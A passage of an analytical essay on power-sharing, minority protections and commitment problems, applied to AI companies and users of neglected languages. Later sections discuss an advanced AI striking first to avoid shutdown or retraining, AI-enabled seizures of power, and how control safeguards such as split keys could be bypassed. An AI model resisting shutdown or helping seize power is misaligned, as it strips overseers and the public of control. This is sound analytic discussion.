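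Moving from no inclusive rules to the full set raised the chance of a war between partners by 0.023 percentage points in an average year and lowered the chance of a rebellion by 0.017 points. The researchers consider these small changes important because such wars are rare. Their data include 15 wars between partners and 35 involving excluded groups, so a few cases could change the estimates.

Formal rules had little effect on war except through the behaviour they encouraged. To check this, Bormann and colleagues treated behaviour as the cause of the rules instead. Behaviour then appeared to affect war directly, and the rules added almost nothing. This makes it fairly clear that practice matters more than the text of a constitution, but it remains unclear whether the rules produce the practice or leaders who already cooperate write such rules.

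Guarantees to named groups may still be necessary when groups don't trust each other. Andreas Juon says in Sciena's *Power-sharing and its side effects* that naming minorities in the rules gives them the strongest guarantee of recognition. After a civil war, according to the article, this is often the only way to secure peace. But it can also shift the grievance to other groups, as it did to Roma and Jews in Bosnia. The dominant group may also resent the guarantees, as Georgian nationalists did.

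### Rules that limit everyone

Independent courts and protected rights have the best record. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that only constraining power-sharing, which limits what anyone in power may do, reduced civil war. They argue that a cabinet post mainly helps the politician who gets it, whereas a court that stops the police from beating villagers helps the people a rebel leader would need to recruit, few of whom will fight if they feel safe.

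*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) addresses the related question of what keeps democracies alive. Between 1975 and 2015, 37 democracies broke down. A democracy lasts only if the winners of elections don't abuse their power, the losers accept defeat, and others, such as the army and ordinary citizens, don't turn against the system. The researchers measured the three types of power-sharing in each democracy, then checked whether it was still a democracy five years later.

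| Type of power-sharing | Civil war (Gates and colleagues) | Survival of democracies in general (Graham and colleagues) | Survival within ten years of a civil war (Graham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | No reduction | No significant effect | Up 8.3% |
| Dispersive | No reduction | No significant effect | Down 19.7% |
| Constraining | Less war | Clearly better | Up 20.9% |

For each type, the last column compares a country near the bottom of the range with one near the top. Democracies had an average 95.1 per cent chance of surviving five years. A country with constraints one standard deviation stronger had a 97.5 per cent chance, so its risk of breakdown was about half as high, at 2.5 per cent rather than 4.9.

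Each type protected against different dangers. Constraints made military coups and violent protest less likely. Inclusion made it harder for an elected leader to seize extra power, presumably because rivals inside the government could notice the attempt early. Dispersion made coups less likely but renewed civil war more likely. A regional government with its own taxes and police can protect a minority, but it can also pay for an army. Leaders who govern separate regions also have fewer chances to learn to trust one another.

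South Africa's 1996 constitution shows how constraints on government can reassure a group that expects to lose elections. It protected property and let judges strike down laws, so business owners and the white minority had less to fear from a government they could not outvote. But this group was wealthy and had recently held power, and property rights do less for people who own little.

Independent courts may be a sign of stability rather than its cause, since stable democracies may find it easier to build them. To try to rule this out, Graham and colleagues measured institutions five years before the outcome, controlled for wealth, civil liberties and past breakdowns, and used instrumental variables such as colonial history. Constraints still predicted survival, including in ten sets of difficult cases such as poor countries and new democracies.

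The evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because Graham and Strøm worked on all three studies by Gates, Graham and Bormann and their colleagues, which classify power-sharing in the same way. The studies also differ slightly over what one of them found. Gates and colleagues say that only constraints promoted peace, while Bormann and colleagues describe the same work as finding that inclusion also helped in societies just out of conflict. The survival of a democracy is a poor measure of whether a minority is content, because a country can hold free elections for decades while the same people lose every time.

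The studies disagree less than they first seem to. Excluded groups rebel more often, so including a group in government appears to make it less likely to rebel. But a rule requiring inclusion may not produce it, and a wider coalition has more partners who can fall out with each other. Constraints avoid that risk because they don't give anyone a share of office to fight over.

### The Ethiopian experiment

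Researchers can randomly assign rules to players in an experiment, which they can't do with countries' constitutions. *High minority power facilitates democratization across ethnic fault lines* (Glowacki, Morath and Rusch, 2023) reports such an experiment, conducted in southern Ethiopia in October 2019. The Sidama, the largest ethnic group in the region, were a month away from a referendum on forming their own state. Many Wolayta, the second-largest group, feared losing political power, and riots had killed at least dozens of people.

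The researchers recruited 120 Sidama and 120 Wolayta men. They matched groups of three with groups of two and gave each set of five players 540 Ethiopian birr (about $18) to divide, which would be 108 birr each if split equally.

In the basic version, each group first chose between a vote and a lottery. If either group chose the lottery, the experimenters kept half the money and gave the other 270 birr to one of the groups at random. If both chose the vote, the five players elected one group by simple majority, and the winning group picked one of five ways to divide the money, from keeping everything to giving it all away. The researchers call the lottery "conflict" because it destroys resources, as a war does. They used neutral words with the players.

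On average, the lottery was worth 67.5 birr to each member of the smaller group and 45 birr to each member of the larger one. A selfish majority would win the vote and keep all 540 birr, so a minority that expected this should have chosen the lottery. Each of the other three versions changed one feature of the game.

| Version | Change from the basic version | Games that ended in conflict | Average payment |
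|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 69.3% | 71.9 birr |
| Same ethnicity | Both groups came from the same ethnic group | 78.7% | 67.1 birr |
| Proportional chance | One of the five votes, drawn at random, decided who divided the money | 72.0% | 70.9 birr |
| Veto | The outvoted group saw the proposed division, then accepted it or chose the lottery | 36.7% | 89.4 birr |

Removing the ethnic difference did not reduce conflict. Conflict appeared to rise, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the first three versions, groups of two chose conflict far more often than groups of three, whoever they faced. This suggests that being outnumbered mattered more than hostility between Sidama and Wolayta. But each version had only 60 people, and the study was designed to detect differences of about 25 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of ethnicity.

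If the minority's members cared only about their average earnings, the proportional chance should have satisfied them. They had two chances in five of winning all 540 birr, which is worth 216 birr to the group, or 108 birr each, well above the 67.5 birr they could expect from the lottery. Yet conflict was as common as before. Glowacki and colleagues suggest that people may object to a procedure that is fair beforehand but leaves one side with nothing.

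Fear of getting nothing doesn't fully explain the result, because most players in all four versions expected the other group to offer either an equal split or a smaller share that was still worth slightly more than the lottery. Minorities may have disliked depending on the majority's goodwill even when they expected the majority to be fairly generous, but the experiment didn't test this.

The veto version gave the outvoted group a direct say in the result. Most majorities were more generous than they needed to be, with 55 per cent offering an equal split and 40 per cent offering the minority 138 birr and keeping 402. But 73 per cent of minority groups would accept nothing less than an equal split, and only 17 per cent would accept 138 birr. If majorities always won the vote and were paired with minorities at random, the offers of 138 birr alone would lead to conflict in about 33 per cent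 of games (40 per cent of offers, of which minorities would reject 83 per cent), close to the observed 36.7 per cent.

The minority's threat to reject an offer was also unusually cheap to carry out. An offer of 138 birr gave each of its two members 69 birr, so rejecting it for a lottery worth 67.5 cost them an average of 1.5 birr each. The rejection cost each of the three majority members 89 birr, the difference between 134 and 45. A minority that stood to lose as much as the majority would have had a weaker threat and might have accepted less.

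The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a veto. In the veto version, the outvoted group saw the offer before it decided, whereas in the other versions both groups chose without seeing one. Only one group could trigger the lottery in the veto version, while either could in the others, and this difference alone would tend to make conflict less common in the veto version. The researchers also warn that players' individual choices in the veto version can't be compared straightforwardly with those in the other versions. A version in which the majority made a binding offer before both groups chose would help show how much of the fall in conflict was due to seeing the offer first.

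The veto in this study also differed from political vetoes. It destroyed half the money, whereas Northern Ireland's petition of concern could leave existing law in place. The players never faced the same opponents twice, so they could not build trust or use the veto repeatedly to extract concessions. All of them were men, and the study is a working paper. It is still the most direct evidence that a minority cooperates more readily when it can refuse a particular outcome than when it has only a fair chance of deciding one.

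### Voice and votes at work

In experiments outside ethnic conflict, people have cooperated more under a rule they helped to choose. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had groups of four play a game in which each player gained by exploiting the others, but everyone did better if all cooperated. The groups voted on whether to penalise exploitation, but a computer sometimes ignored the votes and made the choice at random. The penalty raised cooperation about 40 per cent more when the group chose it than when the computer imposed it. Because the computer intervened at random, the difference was not simply due to cooperative people voting for cooperative rules.

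Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) compared two ways of choosing development projects in 49 Indonesian villages. In some villages all residents could vote, and in others representatives chose at a meeting. Villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute, although the two methods led to fairly similar projects. Voting can therefore help organisers who want cooperation, but a minority can become more satisfied with a decision without getting a better one.

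Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a work target and let some comment before it was fixed, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented when it was too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those with no say did. An AI company could therefore reduce complaints, at least until people notice, by holding consultations it never intends to act on.

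Giving people a voice can also make them more demanding, even as they cooperate more at work. Wu and Paluck randomly assigned work groups in a Chinese factory and an American university to hold a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks, in which workers discussed problems and goals while the supervisor stepped aside. Other groups kept their usual meetings. In the factory, the discussion groups' output rose by about 10 per cent. *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (2020) reports that workers in both places also became more critical of authority in society and more willing to take part in decisions elsewhere.

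### Workers on company boards

Several European countries require companies to give employees seats on their boards, which is the closest established parallel to giving users seats on the board of an AI company. German law once required this of all stock corporations. A 1994 reform exempted small companies founded after a set date, but older ones still had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before and just after that date. Worker seats did not raise wages or discourage investment, and the companies that had them owned more capital.

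In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (2021), by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, found slight gains in productivity and at most small improvements in job quality. Workers were no less likely to quit, which suggests that representation did not make them much more content.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, also compared countries before and after they introduced codetermination laws and found no clear effect on relations between workers and employers. It suggests that one reason is that the laws give workers little authority. Shareholders usually keep a majority or a casting vote, so worker directors can learn what the company plans and argue against it but can't stop it. Many of these countries also had strong unions already, so the board seats could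 add less.

Worker representation seems to improve the flow of information, and it doesn't do the damage that opponents predicted, so these results don't show that it fails. But workers with a third of the seats on a board that decides by majority can't block a decision on their own, and the effects on cooperation are correspondingly small. Putting a few user representatives on an AI company's board would probably have a similar effect.

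### Whether rights would make AI systems cooperate

Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AI systems themselves in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine an advanced AI whose goals conflict with people's. People would want to switch it off or retrain it, so it would have a reason to strike first, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that could keep what it earned would gain more from years of trade than from a fight it might lose, and so would people. The main objection is that this holds only while neither side can win easily. An AI that became far more capable than people might gain little from trading with them, and by then its property and contracts would have made it more powerful. The Ethiopian minority had the opposite problem,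 because the players who needed protection were the ones who would be outvoted.

### Boycotts, lawsuits and withheld data

People who object to an AI company's decisions can stop using its products, sue it or refuse to supply data. Their leverage depends on how much these actions would harm the company and how much they would harm the people taking them. Unlike the Ethiopian minority, most user groups are not in a strong position on both counts.

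Suppose testing a model properly in a neglected language would cost $5 million. If speakers of that language pay the company $2 million a year, a year-long boycott would cost it less than the tests, so it would rather lose them as customers. Now suppose a law requires equal safety across languages, and the speakers have a 10 per cent chance of winning $100 million in damages if the company skips the tests. Its expected loss from skipping them is then $10 million, so it has a reason to pay for them. An enforceable right can therefore give a group leverage that its spending does not, which is one way constraints could protect users as well as citizens.

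Withholding data may be the closest parallel to the veto in Ethiopia. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that controls its own speech recordings, can reject a contract with poor terms and still have its recordings and its own speech recogniser, so it loses little by refusing. A community does not have this choice if a company has already copied its recordings from the internet. It also lacks the choice if it would get no usable speech tools without the company, because refusing would hurt its members more than the company.

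AI companies should also be careful about partial concessions. The wars in Georgia and Bosnia followed offers that governments made and then abandoned. Collapsing states are a poor guide to corporate strategy, and no AI company faces an armed revolt. But if a company invites a language community to help design a safety test, then drops the test before release, it will have brought together the people best able to organise a campaign against it and given them a reason to do so. Keeping a narrow promise is probably safer than making a broad one that the company may withdraw.

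Disputes may also move inside the organisation. If a company gave ten language communities seats on a board with a fixed testing budget, fewer people would protest outside, but the communities would compete over which languages got priority. This is a much milder version of the conflict that Bormann and colleagues found between partners in government. Guaranteeing a minimum level of testing for every language would reduce this competition, at the company's expense.

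Most speakers of neglected languages are not boycotting or suing AI companies. They may be satisfied, or they may lack an organisation, a lawyer or another model to switch to. Cederman and colleagues found that a group's capacity to mobilise affects whether it rebels, so an absence of protest is poor evidence that people feel fairly treated. A company that shares power only to avoid trouble has the least reason to share it with groups that can't easily protest or sue.

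## Why dominant groups grant protections and whether they keep them

A group that can protest or sue may win protection from a company or government that wants to avoid trouble. Once the protest ends, those who granted the protection may find it easier to withdraw than to keep. Social scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise is worth little if the people who make it will later have the power and a reason to break it. ICANN's elected user seats, for example, lasted for only one election.

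The commitment problem can hurt the dominant group too. If a minority expects the majority to break its word, it may reject an offer that would benefit both sides. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), who study authoritarian regimes, therefore say that a ruler truly shares power only if the deal shifts enough power that breaking it would hurt the ruler. A cabinet post that the ruler can take back at will does not meet this standard.

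### The vote as a binding promise

Most Western countries extended the vote to poorer men in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, although the rich expected the new voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered welfare payments instead and kept power, but the poor could threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and elites could stop paying once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could set taxes in quiet years as well.

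A small example illustrates the reasoning and adds repression as an option. (It leaves out most of the original mathematics, to which Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction in 2018.) An elite earns 100 a year and looks ten years ahead. The poor can revolt this year but don't expect another chance. A revolt would take everything from the elite but destroy most of it, leaving the poor 12 a year. Taxes can transfer at most 20 a year, because the elite would hide their income at higher rates. The elite can also send in troops before a revolt starts, at a cost of 50, but if the troops fail, the revolt succeeds.

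| The elite's choice | What the poor get over ten years | What the elite keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 now and promise to continue | 20 if they accept, so they revolt and get 120 | 0 |
| Extend the vote | 200 | 800 |
| Send troops with a 90% chance of success | 12 on average | 855 on average |
| Send troops with an 80% chance of success | 24 on average | 760 on average |

Sharing power beats repression if the troops have less than an 84 per cent chance of success, since 0.84 × 950 is about 800.

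The result changes if the poor can revolt often. An elite that pays only when it feels threatened would then have to pay in most years, so the poor can believe its promise. In the example, the poor would accept payments without the vote if they expected at least five more chances to revolt in the next nine years. A well-organised group may therefore get money instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919.

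Their historical evidence is strongest for Britain. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But he was trying to win over opponents of reform, so he had a reason to stress the danger of revolution. Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded a second act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

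Competition between parties is another possible explanation. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli opposed a modest bill in 1866 but passed the broader 1867 act, perhaps hoping that the new voters would reward him. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the act added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where his party was strong, and he lost the next election. They accept that changing values mattered more when British women gained the vote, partly because this did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. Dominant groups may therefore need less pressure to grant protections when they lose little by doing so.

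France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. This contradicts the theory's assumption that an elite can't take the vote back.

Under this theory, the vote also protects a minority less well than an excluded majority. The vote made the promise binding because the poor outnumbered the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to a smaller group has no value as a commitment, because that group would still be outvoted. A tenth of the electorate needs another protection that the majority can't easily remove, such as a veto or a court.

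### Sharing power in the laboratory

History can't show how much dominant groups would have conceded without a threat, but an experiment can remove the threat. Battaglini and Mechtenberg (2015), in *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?*, put 324 participants into groups of six. Nine times out of ten, a group had four "yellow" players and two "blue" ones, and otherwise the numbers were reversed. The yellows chose the voting rule for an election in which each member of the winning colour earned five points more than each member of the losing colour. Under simple majority, four yellows could always win. Under the "proportional" rule, the computer picked one of the six votes at random, which gave two blues a one-in-three chance of winning.

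When the blues could not punish them, the yellows chose the proportional rule only 12 per cent of the time. In a second version, a blue player could give up one point after the election to take seven from every yellow player, and the yellows chose the proportional rule 27 per cent of the time. In a third, a blue player could end the round as soon as the yellows had chosen the rule, at a small loss to both sides, and they chose the proportional rule 29 per cent of the time. Either threat more than doubled how often the yellows shared power, although a blue player who cared only about points would never have carried it out.

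Sharing power brought the yellows little goodwill. When the yellows won the election, the blues punished them 46 per cent of the time under the proportional rule, compared with 34 per cent under majority rule. Battaglini and Mechtenberg suggest that blues who had a fair chance expected more and were angrier when they lost. The yellows would have earned more on average by choosing majority rule and accepting the punishment. However, players changed colour between rounds, so nobody belonged to a persistent minority. A lasting minority might have punished more often or given up.

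A threat also depends on whether people can act together. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, tested this with 256 students in Finland, using a version of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the division. In their version, one proposer divided 100 points with three responders in each of 20 rounds and had to give each responder at least 10. The responders could contribute points to a common pot, and the more they contributed, the better their chance of wiping out the proposer's share for that round. They lost whatever they contributed, so each had a reason to leave it to the others.

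| How easily responders could act together | Average kept by the proposer | Average given to each responder |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 49 | 17 |
| Hard (nearly everyone had to pay the maximum) | 48 | 17 |
| Medium | 37 | 21 |
| Easy (a small total was usually enough) | 34 | 22 |

Proposers facing the easy rule became more generous in the first round after they learned about it, before anybody had used it against them. Later rejections didn't clearly change their offers. In the hard version, responders became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on. Only the difference between the easy and impossible versions was statistically clear, so the study doesn't show exactly how much each step in difficulty matters.

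The three responders had the same grievance in every version of the game, but they won practically nothing when a threat required almost all of them to contribute. Speakers of a neglected language, scattered across several countries and unknown to one another, are probably in a similar position. An association that could sue or negotiate on their behalf would bring them closer to the version in which fewer people need to contribute.

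### When a strong rival is too dangerous to include

Threats do not always produce concessions. African rulers have often expelled the groups best able to hurt them from government instead of offering them more power. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) explains why. A rival with posts in the government and army can stage a coup. Excluding the rival's ethnic group lowers that risk but makes civil war more likely, because a rival outside the government has to fight one to take power.

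The ruler may reasonably prefer to risk a civil war because, as Paine points out, a coup can succeed within hours and without warning. Suppose that sharing power brings a 10 per cent chance of a coup each year and a 2 per cent chance of a rebellion, and that exclusion reverses these figures. Half of all coups succeed but only a fifth of rebellions do. The ruler's annual risk of losing power is then 5.4 per cent if he shares it and 3 per cent if he doesn't. Exclusion is safer for him even though violence is equally likely either way and a civil war may kill far more people. Sharing becomes safer for him only if exclusion would raise the annual chance of a rebellion above 22 per cent.

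Roessler found that rulers were especially likely to purge the allies who had helped them take power. In the three years after a purge, these allies and members of their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. Rulers presumably purge allies they already suspect, so the purge itself may not explain the whole increase. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, found a similar trade-off between the risk of a coup and the risk of civil war when leaders protected themselves against their own armies.

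Roessler and Ohls conclude in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power-sharing lasts in weak states only if the ruling group and its rival could each mobilise enough people to threaten to retake power if excluded. A small minority can rarely make that threat. It is also less likely to stage a successful coup, so a ruler risks less by including it but also gains less.

Company executives face a milder version of this choice. Directors who can block a bad decision may also be able to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. An executive may therefore prefer to give users an advisory panel, which can't dismiss him, even if a board seat would do more to prevent protests.

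### How advanced AI could reduce leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets have served people partly because governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms needed workers and customers. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, a strike would do little harm to an employer, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries would adopt AI to keep up with their rivals.

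The elite in the earlier example extended the vote because its troops had only an 80 per cent chance of success. If automated forces raised the chance to 95 per cent and cut the cost from 50 to 10, the elite would end up with about 940 under repression, compared with 800 under democracy. The elite would also have a stronger reason to take back a vote it had already granted.

Researchers who study AI-enabled seizures of power worry about a faster way protections could be lost. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to obey, and some of them may refuse or warn the public. If AI systems obeyed one leader and did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a very small group might be enough.

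Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have given their citizens generous benefits but little say in how they are ruled. A government with plenty of AI income might do the same. Norway, however, was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil-rich governments still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so oil wealth is only a partial guide to what AI might do.

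Minorities have the most to lose from automation where their work gives them more influence than their votes do. If a group with 5 per cent of the population supplies most of a country's miners, a strike can win it concessions that it could never win in parliament. Automating the mines would take this power away. If AI replaced most workers, majorities would also lose leverage and could become as dependent on other people's goodwill as persistent minorities are now.

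AI might also change Roessler's trade-off. A ruler with reliable automated guards would have less reason to fear a coup, so including rivals would be safer. But the guards could also put down a rebellion, so he would have less reason to include rivals.

### Reasons to expect some leverage to survive

Companies would still compete for customers. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and a firm that treats its users badly may lose them to a rival. But people mostly spend what they earn from work, so this protection would weaken if AI pushed wages down. Governments could replace the lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for its revenue. Competition also does little for a language community too small for any company to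 want as customers.

Laws can remain in force after a group loses the power it used to win them. Judges, officials and voters often uphold rights from habit or conviction, and a ruler who attacks one right may alarm people who rely on others. *Position* therefore recommends passing tax laws while governments still have a reason to do so. The same advice makes sense for minority protections. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could help draft and interpret laws, and that these laws might become too complex for people to understand without it.

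Elites may also remain divided. If several companies, parties and government agencies control powerful AI systems, each may want allies against the others, and a minority can offer its support to whichever side protects it. The ten voters in the first section's example lost every vote to a united majority but could decide votes between two equal blocs. This reply is the most persuasive one while the division lasts, but it would fail if one company or government gained control of the most capable systems.

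Finally, AI could help small groups organise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and tools for cooperation and bargaining. A translation system could let speakers of ten neglected languages plan a joint campaign, and a legal assistant could help them prepare a complaint. By the logic of the Finnish experiment, the groups might win concessions before they used their new power. But a government could use similar tools to identify the organisers, and a company could change or withdraw the model they relied on.

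None of these replies shows that people would keep as much influence as they have now. But the gloomier argument is a forecast that depends on AI replacing people in nearly all important work. Leverage could decline unevenly, with office workers losing it long before nurses or electricians.

### Making a protection last

A dominant group is less likely to break a promise if doing so is difficult or would harm its own interests. The table compares four ways to create these conditions.

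| Method | What stops the dominant group | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched rules | It can't change the rule without the minority's consent | Officials stop enforcing the rule |
| Outside guarantor | Someone else can punish a breach | The guarantor loses interest or power |
| Control of a needed resource | The minority can withhold it | The dominant group finds a substitute |
| Technical safeguards | It can't operate a system alone | It gets a copy or builds another system |

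Moravia entrenched its electoral rules so that German deputies could block a change by not attending. An AI company's charter could protect user directors' seats in a similar way, but the owners might still move the model to a company with a different charter, so the protection should transfer with the model.

A rule also needs somebody willing to enforce it. The American constitution has barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race since 1870. But after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, southern states kept most of them from voting for decades through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests, even though the constitutional ban remained in place. Robert Powell (2024), in *Power sharing with weak institutions*, makes the related point that when a country's institutions are weak, even an elite that wants to keep its word finds it hard to commit itself, and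 its opponents have little reason to trust it.

An outside guarantor can help protect a minority if the dominant group needs something from the guarantor. A regulator that can exclude a company from a large market has more influence over that company than the League of Nations had over Poland after Poland stopped cooperating. But guarantors have their own interests, and a government that wants investment from an AI company may not punish the company for neglecting a small language.

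A group that controls something valuable depends less on outsiders. In weak states, this often means controlling weapons, but Meng and colleagues note that a group that can defend its share of power may also be able to seize the rest. Data carries less of this risk. Te Hiku Media can refuse to license its Māori recordings, but it can't use them to take over an AI company, so the company has less reason to fear giving it a say. This leverage could shrink, though, because developers may need less data over time, as Keegan and Eng's synthetic Māori voice suggests.

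Technical safeguards could prevent one person from commanding a powerful system. One option is to divide control of it, as in the proposed international AGI project. If five of seven key-holders must agree before anyone can change the system's instructions, any three can block a change, but a minority organisation with one part of the key needs two allies to do so. Developers could also train the system to refuse orders that break specified laws and to report attempts to give them.

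These safeguards work only if nobody can get around them. A government with an unprotected copy of the model wouldn't need the key, and a developer that could retrain the system in secret could remove its refusals. Independent inspectors would have to check the software and find out which data centres were training other models.
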